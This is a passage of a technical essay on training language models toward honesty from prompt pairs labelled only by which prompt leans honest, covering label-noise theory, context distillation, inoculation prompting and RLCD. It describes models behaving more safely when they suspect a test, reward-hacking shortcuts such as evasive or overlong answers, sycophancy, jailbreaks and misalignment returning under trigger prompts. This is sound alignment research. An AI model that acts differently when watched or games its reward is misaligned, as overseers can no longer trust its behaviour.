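No labeller removes reversals from Dietz's pairs, but random reversals would do little harm beyond shrinking the gap. Swapping the two members in a fraction r of the labeller's pairs, regardless of what the answers contain, multiplies the gap by 1 − 2r. With one pair in five swapped, the honest shares move from 95% and 76% to 91% and 80%, so the gap falls from 19 points to 11 and the trainer needs about 2.8 times as much data.

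The scorers stay in the same order, as they do with two batches. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) explains why purely random label errors preserve the expected ranking of classifiers. *Learning from Noisy Similar and Dissimilar Data* (2020) contains a related proof for pairs labeled "same class" or "different class".

Random reversals do upset the subtraction in the unbiased formula, but in the shop the damage is small. Take again the detector that flags 17% of the honest-leaning answers and 31% of the lie-leaning ones, and whose true error is 12%. With h = 0.8, the formula gives

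(0.17 − 0.8 × 0.83) + (0.69 − 0.2 × 0.31) = 0.134,

or 13.4%. In effect, it weights wrongly flagged honest answers by 0.78 and missed lies by 0.18, where the true weights are 0.8 and 0.2. This depends on the shop's lie rates happening to lie close to those the labeller would produce. At lie rates of 1% and 39%, with the same average, the weights would be 1.05 and 0.45, and the trained detector would flag far too many honest answers.

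In general, the trainer can't solve this problem by learning the error rates from the data. In *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise*, Bakshi and Maity (2023) assumed that the learner knows how common each class is but not how often each class is mislabelled. They proved that the data then determine the most accurate classifier only if there are two equally common classes. The labeller's pairs avoid this problem because h also determines the error rates, which it doesn't do in Dietz's setting.

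### Reversed pairs that follow a topic

Reversals are much more dangerous when they cluster by topic. Suppose the sales hint makes the assistant more likely to lie on most topics but more careful on one fifth of them, such as fire risks and product recalls.

| Topics | Lie rate without the hint | Lie rate with the hint | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four fifths | 10% | 30% | +20 |
| One fifth | 30% | 10% | −20 |
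| All | 14% | 26% | +12 |

The honest-leaning batch is still more honest on average across all topics. A scorer too simple to treat topics differently would learn a single ranking from that average, and would rank honest answers above lies everywhere. A flexible scorer can distinguish questions about recalls, where the honest-leaning batch contains more lies, so it learns to reward honesty on four fifths of the topics and lies on the rest.

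Testing on batch labels makes the problem worse, because it leads a trainer to choose a scorer that rewards lies about fire risks over a perfect honesty scorer. When the two answers concern the same topic, the perfect scorer ranks the honest-leaning one higher 56% of the time, counting ties as half. The other scorer, which flips its ranking on the reversed topics, scores 60%.

More data cannot correct this. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, studied labels whose error rates vary between examples. They assume that, at every point, the chances of mislabelling a positive and of mislabelling a negative add up to less than one. For batch labels, this holds exactly where the gap is positive. If the two chances are also equal at each point, any method that is consistent for accuracy on the noisy labels is also consistent for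 accuracy on the true ones. Dietz's relative knowledge must therefore hold on every topic the scorer can distinguish, which is a much stronger requirement than holding on average.

Even where the gap is positive throughout, uneven error rates make most cut-offs unreliable. Menon and colleagues showed that only the cut-off at one half stays correct. To flag answers with less than a 90% chance of being honest, a trainer using noisy labels would need a cut-off of 82% where 10% of the labels are wrong and 58% where 40% are. The trainer can't set the right cut-off without knowing the error rate on each topic.

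Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) showed in *Label Noise* that if the best guess from noisy labels differs from the best guess from true labels on a fifth of cases, then in the worst case every learning method has at least 10 percentage points of avoidable error, however much data it receives. Ignoring the noise adds at most 20 points of avoidable error in the long run, so elaborate corrections can improve on this only a little. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, similarly concluded that learning from noisy examples is impossible without clean examples or strong assumptions.

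A simple scorer for honesty, such as a linear one, would be less able to learn a separate rule for recalls, unless its features already combined the topic with honesty. Zhu and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to features that a network had learned without labels, and got the best results then known on a set of images with human labelling errors, without correcting for the errors.

### Why a hint might backfire

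Reversals may cluster because the model recognises some prompts as tests. A question about fire risk may look like a safety researcher's trap when it appears next to a statement that the shop badly needs the sale. If the model is more honest when it suspects a test, the intended temptation makes it less likely to lie, but only on those topics.

The evidence that suspicion changes behaviour is mixed, and most of it concerns misconduct other than lying. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews it. Schoen and others found that reasoning about being evaluated made models take covert actions less often, but Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that open-weight models' stated awareness of a test had little effect on their behaviour on benchmarks. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) manipulated models' internal activity to suppress their awareness of a test. Some models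 then behaved more safely, while others, notably Qwen3, carried out harmful tasks about twice as often, so the same hint could have opposite effects on two models.

Reading the model's reasoning may not reveal the problem. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that researchers had trained to add type annotations to its code only during evaluations. They looked for cases in which it added the annotations without mentioning an evaluation. A trainer could check which way a hint points on each topic by using laboratory questions with known answers, but a model that recognises tests may recognise those as well.

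### When the size of the difference is known

A relative label has the same force whether one answer is slightly or overwhelmingly more likely to be honest. Wang and colleagues asked what a trainer could do with the size of the difference. For a pair x and x′, they define the confidence difference

c = P(x′ is honest) − P(x is honest),

where each probability depends on the content of the answer. Their formula counts x as honest with weight h − c and as a lie with weight 1 − h + c, and x′ as honest with weight h + c and as a lie with weight 1 − h − c. Averaged over all the partners that x might have, h − c equals the probability that x is honest, which is the weight it ought to have.

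The method does not have to exclude reversed pairs, in which the honest answer looked more like a lie than its partner did. It includes them with their probabilities, like any other pair. The method also nearly meets Dietz's cancellation requirement, because if both answers are equally likely to be honest, c is zero and both get the same weight.

On USPS with equal classes, the repaired version of this method reached 96% accuracy, compared with 86% for the best method that used only comparisons and 98% for training on true labels. In some tests it matched or beat the comparison-only method with a tenth of the data. But Wang and colleagues computed the differences with a classifier they had trained on true labels. In a test on a video app, they calculated the differences from the share of each video that users had watched, and neither source has an equivalent for lies.

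In the shop, the trainer knows at most that the lie rates differ by 20 points, and could enter −0.2 as the difference c for every pair. If the content of each answer determines whether it is a lie, the true difference is 0 for the 66 tied pairs, −1 for the 27 in the right order and +1 for the 7 reversed ones, so the entered value is wrong by 0.43 on average. Wang and colleagues proved that errors in c raise the bound on the risk by four times their average size, multiplied by the largest possible penalty. Here the bound would exceed the largest possible penalty, so it would guarantee nothing. A wrong value of h adds to the bound in the same way, and in their experiments a 20% error in h lowered accuracy on some datasets.

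Wang, Niu and Sugiyama (2026) present the method with the same requirements in *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning*. *Learning from Similarity-Confidence and Confidence-Difference* (2025) adds the probability that both members belong to the same class, and improves accuracy. Tate, Sugiyama and Uchida (2026), in *Binary Classification from Coupled Pairwise Labels*, combine plain comparisons with labels that mark whether the two classes are the same. For honesty, such labels would mark the tied pairs, which the trainer cannot identify.

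### Methods that model the errors

People misjudge some comparisons more often than others, so research on human preferences increasingly studies errors that depend on content. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) adds a small network to preference optimisation that estimates the probability that each pair's recorded preference is reversed. The network can estimate this because the method assumes a particular model of what people really prefer. For the recall questions, the trainer has no comparable model of when the assistant lies, so it cannot distinguish a consistent reversal from a correct label.

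*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives less weight to unreliable pairs. In simulations, it lowered the relative error of the learned parameters by 0.25 compared with ordinary DPO when pairs were flipped at random, but by only 0.14 when the flips depended on features of the pair. All the methods compared were tuned on clean validation data, which for honesty would be a set of answers already known to be honest or lies.

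## One answer scored under two different prompts

In Dietz's own mechanism, the trainer pretends that both inputs produced the same answer and rewards the difference, so no separate scorer is needed. *Can we train models to be honest without any examples of dishonesty?* leaves the formula open, but the result depends heavily on it. With one simple version, the model learns nothing. Another version makes the model lie more, and reversing its sign makes the model lie less.

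### A reward that ignores the answer

Suppose the trainer uses the relative label directly as a reward, giving +1 to every answer to the honest-leaning input and −1 to every answer to the lie-leaning input. On average, reinforcement learning with this reward leaves the model unchanged.

To see why, write π(y | x) for the probability that the model gives answer y to input x, and ∇ for the gradient, the direction in which the weights must move to raise a quantity fastest. The policy gradient is the average of the reward times ∇ log π(y | x) over the model's own answers. A reward r that depends only on the input is the same for every answer, so the average is

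r Σ π(y | x) ∇ log π(y | x) = r Σ ∇π(y | x) = r ∇1 = 0,

where the sums run over all possible answers. The first step holds because ∇ log π = ∇π/π. The probabilities of all answers add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so their sum has no gradient. *KL for a KL* (2026) uses this identity to prove that subtracting a baseline from the reward does not bias training. Here the entire reward is a baseline.

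Suppose the shop's assistant can give only two answers, the honest "the pump often fails" and the lie "no known faults", and lies 10% of the time without the sales hint. The log-odds of lying are the logarithm of the ratio of the lie's probability to the honest answer's. With a reward of +1 and a step size of one, sampling the honest answer lowers the log-odds by 0.1, and sampling the lie raises them by 0.9. The average change is 0.9 × (−0.1) + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

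Random labelling mistakes don't change this. According to *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026), the added term may itself be random, as long as it is independent of the answer given the prompt. Individual updates still push the model in random directions unless the training algorithm prevents this. GRPO, a common algorithm, samples several answers to the same prompt and subtracts their mean reward, as *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) describes. If the reward depends only on the prompt, this subtraction leaves every answer with exactly zero.

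Fine-tuning a model on its own answers has the same problem if the prompt doesn't change. For one experiment in *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) wanted to do this but expected the updates to be negligible. They discarded every answer containing a word that began with "a" so that the training data would differ from what the model already wrote.

A relative label can therefore help in reinforcement learning only if something makes the reward depend on the answer. A scorer trained on two batches does this because it computes the reward from the answer. Dietz's pretence has a different effect because it pairs the answer with an input that did not produce it.

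### The update with either sign

Let x be the honest-leaning input and x′ the lie-leaning one, which adds the sentence about the shop badly needing the sale. The model writes an answer y to x. The most direct reading of Dietz's proposal is to reward y under x and penalise it under x′:

update = ∇ log π(y | x) − ∇ log π(y | x′).

The term for x averages to zero, as before, because the model wrote y in response to x. The term for x′ has a nonzero average because the model would give answers with different probabilities in response to x′. On average, the update increases the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the model's behaviour on x to its behaviour on x′, treating the behaviour on x as fixed. This divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. The update therefore pushes behaviour under the hint away from behaviour without it, making the model more sensitive to the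 hint.

In the shop, the assistant lies 30% of the time with the hint. An answer sampled without the hint is honest 90% of the time, and penalising that honest answer under the hint raises the log-odds of lying there by 0.3. The other 10% of the time the sampled answer is a lie, and penalising it lowers the log-odds by 0.7. The average change is

0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.7 = +0.20,

which is exactly the gap, b − a. The same algebra gives b − a for any two lie rates. A step of size one takes the lie rate under the hint from 30% to about 34%. This widens the gap and makes the next step larger, so the assistant moves towards always lying when the hint is present.

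The update fails because the relative label describes the prompt, not the answer. Both members of a pair contain the same answer, so if "no known faults" is a lie without the hint, it is also a lie with it. Of 100 such pairs, 90 contain two honest answers, 10 contain two lies, and none contains one of each. There are a few exceptions, since "We don't mind whether you buy it" could be honest without the sentence about the sale and a lie with it, and a hint could also change what the model represents as true. Otherwise every pair is a tie, and the update doesn't meet Dietz's requirement that ties do no harm, because the rewards sum to zero but the average weight change is not zero.

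Reversing the sign penalises y under x and rewards it under x′. The average change in the log-odds is now −0.20, and one step takes the lie rate under the hint from 30% to about 26%. Training keeps lowering the rate until it reaches 10%, where the gap closes and the average update becomes zero.

Dietz's post does not specify which of the two inputs the model should answer. If the model answers the lie-leaning input, its behaviour without the hint changes instead.

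| Input the model answers | Pair the trainer rewards | Lie rate that changes | Average change in log-odds of lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest-leaning | Honest-leaning | With the hint | +0.20, away from 10% |
| Honest-leaning | Lie-leaning | With the hint | −0.20, towards 10% |
| Lie-leaning | Honest-leaning | Without the hint | +0.20, towards 30% |
| Lie-leaning | Lie-leaning | Without the hint | −0.20, away from 30% |

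Rewarding the honest-leaning pair increases lying whichever input the model answers, even though it looks like the right choice. The option in the last row reduces lying in this example, but it is risky with a real model. It pushes the model away from everything it writes under the hint, which could lead to gibberish, since gibberish is further from those answers than honest prose is.

The calculation also treats the two behaviours as separate, but a real model uses the same weights for both inputs. A change in how it answers with the hint will probably carry over somewhat to how it answers without it. Experiments with other traits offer some evidence of how much.

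### Copying the honest-leaning behaviour

Dietz suspected that someone had already tried something similar. With the helpful sign, the update is a form of context distillation, which trains a model to behave under one prompt as it would under another. The method goes back to *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), in which researchers gave a model a 4,600-word prompt meant to make it helpful, honest and harmless. They recorded the probabilities of its 50 most likely choices for each next word or word fragment, then trained models to match them without the prompt. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) uses the same model as teacher and student, with different prompts. In the shop, the teacher would be the assistant without the sales sentence, and the student would be the assistant with it.

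*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) used this kind of copying to make models ignore misleading cues. The researchers collected a model's answers to clean prompts and fine-tuned it to give those answers when the cue was present. They needed no correct answers, and training on one bias also reduced eight others. But the method requires a prompt without the bias, which doesn't exist for some biases. For example, if a model favours whichever option comes first, any prompt that lists the options has to put one of them first. Likewise, if the shop's assistant lies for reasons unrelated to the prompt, the trainer has no prompt that produces more honest answers to copy.

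*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on Google's Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers added a sentence in which the user favours a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, then trained the model to respond as it had without that sentence. The models agreed with wrong users less often, and their accuracy on ordinary questions did not fall. The researchers also tried DPO on the prompt with the added sentence, using the model's answer to the original prompt as the preferred answer and its answer to the prompt with the added sentence as the rejected one. DPO worked extremely well on the smallest model but worst of all the methods on Gemini. These results don't measure lying, because a model that agrees with a user may have been persuaded.

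Copying can make a model only as honest as it already is on the honest-leaning input, so the assistant in the shop would still lie 10% of the time. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) shows that the result can be worse. Africa and Mani first trained models to be sycophantic, using arithmetic conversations in which the user was always right, and then applied the same kind of copying. The models confirmed wrong answers more often, by 10.0 percentage points on average, but the rate fell in 35% of runs, so the direction is uncertain. A variant that copies the model's internal activations instead of its answers raised the rate by 18.8 points, and the rate fell in only 10% of runs. Africa and Mani think their results differ from those of Irpan and colleagues because their own models were already sycophantic on clean prompts, so the copied answers often contained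 the fault. In models trained to exploit flaws in how their work is graded, however, copying answers reduced that behaviour by 48.5 points.

An honesty prompt may also have no effect for training to copy. In *Trilemma* (2026), AI agents faced a conflict between honesty, confidentiality and an employer's task. When the prompt included a paragraph asking for honesty, 28 of 100 agents made false claims, compared with 30 without it, a difference within the noise. The average update is proportional to this difference, so a pair of prompts that differed only in that paragraph would teach the model almost nothing.

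### Using the difference as a score

Dietz's phrase "rewards the difference" has another possible meaning. The trainer could calculate how much more probable an answer is without the hint than with it, and use the logarithm of that ratio as the reward:

reward = log π(y | x) − log π(y | x′).

This reward depends on the answer, unlike the bare relative label. In the shop, the honest answer gets log(0.9/0.7) = +0.25 and the lie gets log(0.1/0.3) = −1.10. The best scorer for two batches would have to learn the underlying ratios, 1.29 and 0.33, from data. A language model can supply them directly because it assigns a probability to every answer.

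If the assistant answers with the hint present and the trainer recalculates the reward as the model changes, the method is again context distillation. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the student also writes its own answers, and training moves the probabilities it assigns them closer to the teacher's. The reward shrinks to zero as the two behaviours converge, so the lie rate under the hint stops at 10%.

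If the trainer instead calculates the ratios once from the original model and keeps them fixed, training can go further. Suppose the objective is the average reward minus the KL divergence from the original model, with equal weight on each. The best model then multiplies each answer's original probability by its ratio and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the shop, this lowers the lie rate from 30% to 10% with the hint and from 10% to 2.8% without it. Of the versions considered here, this comes closest to what Dietz wanted. But as with two batches, a hint that changes the style of honest answers would distort the scores, and ties cancel only on average.

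Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, built a training method around such ratios. One of their prompts describes an AI that follows strict ethical guidelines, and the other describes an AI that can produce any content regardless of morality. For each pair of answers, they subtracted one answer's log-ratio from the other's and used this score in DPO to set how strongly training should favour the better answer. They compared a version of Llama 2 trained with the score to one trained without it, using GPT-4 to judge harmlessness. The version trained with the score won 30% of comparisons, lost 17% and tied the rest. They also tested helpfulness, but not honesty.

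### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting provides more evidence about training an answer under a changed prompt. The trainer starts with finished answers that teach something useful but also show an unwanted behaviour. During fine-tuning, the trainer adds an instruction to behave that way, then removes it when the model is deployed. Because the instruction already makes the behaviour likely, the model has less to learn from seeing it. For example, a trainer whose conversations about selling washing machines contain some lies might add "say whatever it takes to sell" to every prompt, so that the assistant learns about washing machines without learning to lie by default.

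Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues tested this in four settings in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). The unwanted behaviour became less common in each, mostly with little loss of the skill learned from the data. They also measured how strongly each candidate instruction elicited the behaviour before training, and correlated this with how well the instruction worked as an inoculation.

| Unwanted behaviour | Model | Correlation |
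|---|---|---|
| Code written only to pass the visible test | Mixtral Instruct | 0.57 |
| Code written only to pass the visible test | Qwen 2 7B base | None, as no instruction elicited it |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong arithmetic | Gemma 2B Instruct | 0.57 |
| Abusive replies to Reddit posts | Qwen 2 7B base | 0.69 |
| Scoring reviews by whether they mention ambiance | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.90 |

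None of these behaviours is lying. Agreeing with wrong arithmetic comes closest, but the researchers did not check whether the model knew that the user was wrong. In that setting, the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked as an inoculation, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. Choosing instructions by how strongly they elicit lying would be difficult, because the trainer would need to measure how often the model lies.

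Wichers and colleagues also propose a simple formula for how training under one prompt affects behaviour under another:

change without the instruction = k × (level in the training answers − level the instruction already elicits).

The number k measures how fully the effect carries over. If 30% of the training answers are lies, fine-tuning on them under an ordinary prompt that elicits 10% lies would raise the ordinary lie rate by k × 20 percentage points. Fine-tuning on the same answers under a hint that already elicits 30% would change nothing. Context distillation is the opposite case, in which the model is trained on answers with 10% lies under a prompt that elicits 30%. The formula then predicts that lying would also fall without the hint, which the calculation with separate behaviours could not show. The lie rate without the hint starts at 10%, so it cannot fall by 20 points, and the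 formula at best predicts only the direction of the change.

In a test on GPT-4.1 mini, k was close to 1 for eight traits such as brevity, playfulness and scepticism, and somewhat lower when the effects were large. If the same held for lying, copying honest-leaning answers into the hinted context would help in both contexts, and using the harmful sign would do damage in both.

In the same test, inoculating against one trait sometimes kept the model from learning another. Inoculating against brevity left playfulness almost intact when the training answers were both playful and brief. But when the answers were empathetic and playful, inoculating against playfulness also prevented the model from learning empathy, because an instruction to be playful already made it more empathetic. A sales hint that encourages both lying and clear explanation might similarly stop the assistant from learning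 to explain things clearly.

### Behaviour that returns with the prompt

Inoculation often makes a behaviour conditional on the prompt instead of removing it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often in capitals. They also studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training almost eliminated this broader misbehaviour under ordinary prompts. But it returned under other prompts, including "You write secure code", which seems to be the opposite instruction.

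Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, measured the difference in a 7-billion-parameter model. After inoculation, the model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with an empty prompt and 48.1% of the time with the malicious instruction used in training. The researchers compared the model's internal activity under various prompts with its activity on the inoculated training examples. Similarity in internal activity had a correlation of 0.89 with the amount of misalignment that returned, compared with 0.67 for similarity in the prompts' wording. A trainer therefore can't rely on a prompt's wording to predict whether it will bring the behaviour back.

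Dubiński and colleagues came closest to studying honesty with a dataset called Obvious Lies, made up of trivia questions with confident, deliberately wrong answers. During training, the prompt described a model that gives obviously incorrect answers to trivia and is truthful about everything else. When GPT-4.1 was later given the same prompt with unrelated questions, its answers were misaligned 11.6% of the time if it had written the training answers itself, and 21.6% if another model had written them. These figures measure broad misbehaviour, so they don't show how often the model would lie when nobody had asked it to.

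In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replace the instruction with an adapter, a small set of extra weights. They train it on examples of the unwanted behaviour, then keep it attached and frozen while a second adapter learns the task. Afterwards they discard the first adapter. In nine experiments, this family of methods offered better trade-offs on average between suppressing the unwanted trait and keeping the wanted one, but the results were too uncertain to show by how much. The basic version also left fewer and weaker triggers than inoculation prompting. The unwanted traits included sycophancy and hate speech, but not lying. To use the method for honesty, a trainer would need examples of lies to train the first adapter, and a lie-leaning batch in which 70% of the answers are honest would be a poor substitute.

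Context distillation can remove some of the remaining triggers. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained inoculated models to respond to the inoculation prompt as they did without it. Misalignment under that prompt fell to nearly zero on average across three models, and the models also behaved better under paraphrases and indirect versions of it. This is Dietz's update with the helpful sign, applied to a model that behaved well on the clean prompt. This study also measured broad misalignment rather than lying.

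## Answers written under opposite instructions

A model learns nothing from a relative label used directly as the reward, but a scorer can turn the label into a reward that depends on the answer. Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) built a full training pipeline this way in *RLCD*. Their pipeline is the nearest precedent for Dietz's proposal, although its models are long out of date. They used it to improve harmlessness, helpfulness and the quality of story outlines, and did not measure honesty.

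### From two prompts to a trained model

For harmlessness, RLCD ("reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation") starts from about 40,000 conversations that stop where the assistant should speak next. A program turns each conversation into two prompts that differ only in short phrases in brackets. One asks for a "(harmless response)", for example, and the other for a "(harmful response)". In each prompt, the assistant's earlier turns carry the opposite phrase, to sharpen the contrast. The same language model answers both prompts, and the answer to the first counts as better without anyone reading it.

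A preference model then learns from these pairs how to score answers. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the original model on ordinary conversations, using the score as the reward and penalising drift from its original behaviour.

The label is usable because the scorer isn't given the phrase that produced the answer. It can predict the label only from the answer's content, so in the shop example it would have to score "the pump often fails" and "no known faults" differently.

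With enough data and a flexible enough scorer, the standard formula for comparisons leads to a known score. Take two answers, one from each input, without knowing which is which. The odds that y came from the honest-leaning input and z from the lie-leaning one, and not the reverse, are

P(y | honest-leaning) P(z | lie-leaning) / [P(z | honest-leaning) P(y | lie-leaning)].

The formula sets the logarithm of these odds equal to the difference between the two scores, so, up to a constant,

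score(y) = log P(y | honest-leaning) − log P(y | lie-leaning).

A language model's own probabilities could supply this log-ratio, but here it is learned from samples. In the shop, 27 pairs are in the right order for every 7 that are reversed, so an honest answer scores log(27/7) = 1.35 more than a lie.

Copying honest-leaning answers lowers the lie rate without the sales hint only to 10%, but reinforcement learning on this score can then lower it further. With equal weight on the reward and the drift penalty, training multiplies the odds of lying by 7/27, and the rate falls to 2.8%, as it does with fixed log-ratios. Halving the penalty squares that factor and lowers the rate to 0.7%.

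Yang and colleagues compared their method, RLCD, with fine-tuning a model on the answers to the positive prompts alone. When a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the training answers, GPT-4 judged RLCD's replies less harmful in 69.7% of comparisons. But human raters saw almost no difference in harmlessness, with average scores of 4.51 and 4.49.

### Inaccurate labels and mixed results

The main competing method was AI feedback, in which a language model writes two answers to the same plain prompt and then judges which is better. Yang and colleagues checked both methods' labels by training a separate reward model on human preferences and counting how often its preferences matched the labels. The table shows the percentage that matched.

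| Source of the label | Harmlessness, 7B | Harmlessness, 30B | Helpfulness, 7B | Helpfulness, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite prompts | 54 | 60 | 68 | 74 |
| AI judge | 44 | 46 | 56 | 66 |

The shop's relative labels would score 60% on this measure, because they are right for 27 pairs in 100 and would be right by chance on about half of the 66 ties. An accuracy of 54% means a gap of only 8 points between right and wrong labels, which requires about six times as much data as the shop's gap of 20 points. The separate reward model also makes mistakes, so the true accuracies may be somewhat higher.

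Despite the weak labels, the trained models did well at the smaller scale. The next table shows the percentage of 1,000 comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred RLCD to AI feedback. The columns give the size of the model that generated the preference data. The model trained with reinforcement learning always had 7 billion parameters.

| Task | 7B data | 30B data |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 84.8 | 60.3 |
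| Helpfulness | 85.4 | 47.8 |
| Story outlines | 78.5 | 35.9 |

RLCD's advantage shrank at 30B and reversed on two of the tasks. Human raters, who compared 200 examples per task, still rated RLCD equal or slightly better on all three. When the 30B judge also received worked examples, GPT-4 preferred the answers of the model trained with AI feedback on harmlessness by 57.9% to 42.1%, though many of those answers had become a stock apology.

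The 84.8% was measured against an easy opponent. On 2,000 human-labelled pairs about harmlessness, the preference model trained on the 7B judge's labels matched the human labels only 35.6% of the time, which is worse than chance. RLCD's own preference model matched them 52.4% of the time, yet GPT-4 still preferred the model trained with it to the untrained one in 82.8% of comparisons. A scorer that ranks difficult pairs barely better than chance may still push a model the right way on average. GPT-4's preferences may also partly reflect something other than harmlessness.

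The contrast between the prompts seems to matter more than the positive phrase itself. Yang and colleagues tried AI feedback with that phrase in the prompt for both answers, and RLCD still won 81.2% of harmlessness comparisons against this version.

### Two rules for building the prompts

Yang and colleagues give two rules for a pair of prompts. The first prompt should be more likely than the second to produce the trait, ideally by a wide margin. Their wording should otherwise be as similar as possible, so that the answers differ little in anything else.

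These rules conflict. Telling the shop assistant to "say whatever it takes to sell" would raise its lie rate more than mentioning that the shop needs the sale, but it would probably also make the honest answers pushier. Yang and colleagues found that their method picked up very small hints, and they suggest that similar wording is often more worth aiming for. That would also be the better choice in the shop example, since more data can make up for a small difference in lie rates but not for a change in style.

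The paper's own prompts would be poor for training honesty. Only two of the 16 harmlessness pairs mention honesty, and one of those contrasts a "helpful, honest, inoffensive response" with an "unhelpful, dishonest, toxic response". A scorer could separate the answers from that pair by toxicity alone.

Later work on training against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to extract harmful answers, supports the second rule. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, trained six models with DPO on 10,000 prompts and varied where the answers came from. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen answer and the model itself wrote the rejected one, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, yet the model remained easy to jailbreak. Models were safest when they had written both answers themselves and a reward model had ranked them. A linear classifier could easily separate chosen from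 rejected answers in the GPT-4o pairs, which suggests that the models trained on those pairs had learned to recognise GPT-4o's style.

If the hint changes only how often the assistant lies, even a perfect scorer reaches an AUC of just 0.60 on the shop's batch labels. An AUC of 0.90 would require the lying rates in the two batches to differ by 80 points. A trainer who sees that score and doubts that the hint is that strong should conclude that the scorer has found a shortcut.

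### Politeness, evasion and length

Models trained with RLCD learned several shortcuts. In early trials, the model started most replies with "Thank you" or "Sorry" because this raised its reward, so Yang and colleagues removed many mentions of politeness from the prompts. When they used prompts about harmlessness alone, the model often gave answers unrelated to the conversation. Irrelevant answers are rarely harmful, and GPT-4 still preferred this version to the untrained model on harmlessness in 80.8% of comparisons.

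An assistant that answers every question about the washing machine with "please see the manual" never lies. If such replies are more common without the sales hint, the scorer will reward them, and the lie rate will fall while the customer learns nothing. A trainer would need to measure both how informative the answers are and how often they are lies.

Length is another possible shortcut. With 7B data, RLCD's answers to requests for help averaged 118 tokens (words or word fragments), compared with 79 for the untrained model and 35 for AI feedback. Its story outlines averaged 116 tokens, compared with 55 for AI feedback. Yang and colleagues point out that longer answers may be better for these tasks. Length also can't explain every win, because with 30B data RLCD's harmlessness answers were slightly shorter than those from AI feedback, and GPT-4 still preferred them. But length would be a poor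 guide to honesty. An honest account of the pump may well be longer than "no known faults", but a scorer that learned to reward length would also reward a long, detailed lie.

### Labels on close pairs

A judge has most trouble with two answers that are nearly equal. Yang and colleagues use a simple model to argue that labels from prompts can be more accurate than a judge's even for these pairs. In the model, each answer has a true value for the trait, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one. The judge estimates each value with an independent error that also has a standard deviation of one. It labels 75% of all pairs correctly, but only 52.8% of pairs whose true values differ by at most 0.2.

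With opposite prompts, the two answers come from distributions with different averages. If the averages are three standard deviations apart, the label is right for 57.4% of the close pairs. The reason is that when two values happen to fall close together, the higher one is still more likely to have come from the higher distribution. If m is the distance between the averages and d the true difference within a pair, the probability of a correct label works out as

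1 / (1 + e^(−md)).

For m = 3 and d = 0.1, which is typical of the close pairs, this gives 57.4%.

The figure depends heavily on the assumed distance of three, at which 98% of all labels would be correct. The highest accuracy Yang and colleagues measured was 74%, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.9 and an accuracy of only 52.3% on close pairs. That is no better than the judge in the model, although real judges also fell short of the 75% accuracy assumed in the model. Close pairs are mostly not a problem with lies, because an answer either is a lie or is not. The equivalent of a close pair is a tie, where both answers are lies or neither is, so no label is right.

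### Rescoring the pairs

A trainer could use opposite prompts only to generate varied answers, then let a judge decide which is better. Yang and colleagues also tested this variant. With 7B data, GPT-4 preferred the original method, which labels answers by their prompts, on harmlessness in 86.0% of comparisons, so the small model was better at producing a contrast than at recognising one. With 30B data the figure was 54.6%, and the rescored version won 63.6% of comparisons on story outlines. Stronger models may thus make the prompt label unnecessary for traits they can judge well. This helps little with honesty, because the judge would have to recognise the lies.

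Liu and colleagues rescored pairs with their log-ratio score instead of a judge's verdict. Their method, DLMA, generates the answers as RLCD does. Ordinary DPO initially pushes equally hard on every pair, but DLMA makes the push depend on the score R, the difference between the two answers' log-ratios, which it limits to between −40 and 40. With their settings, the initial strength is

1 / (1 + e^(−0.2R))

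of the maximum. A pair with R = 10 gets 88%, a pair with R = 0 gets 50%, and a pair with R = −10, which is probably reversed, gets 12%. The method thus weakens doubtful labels but never reverses them. It also doesn't meet Dietz's cancellation requirement for individual pairs, since a pair with no measurable difference still gets half the full push towards the first answer.

On pairs that the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 had written, the sign of R agreed with GPT-4 in 77.4% and 81.6% of cases. When asked which answer was better, the same models agreed with GPT-4 in only 55.5% and 56.5% of cases. On text from other sources, the sign of R agreed with GPT-4 only about 54% of the time. A shop could accept this limitation because its assistant writes all the answers.

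The score R contains information about the answers themselves, not just about which prompt produced each one. Even when a single plain prompt had produced both answers, GPT-4's preference became stronger as R rose.

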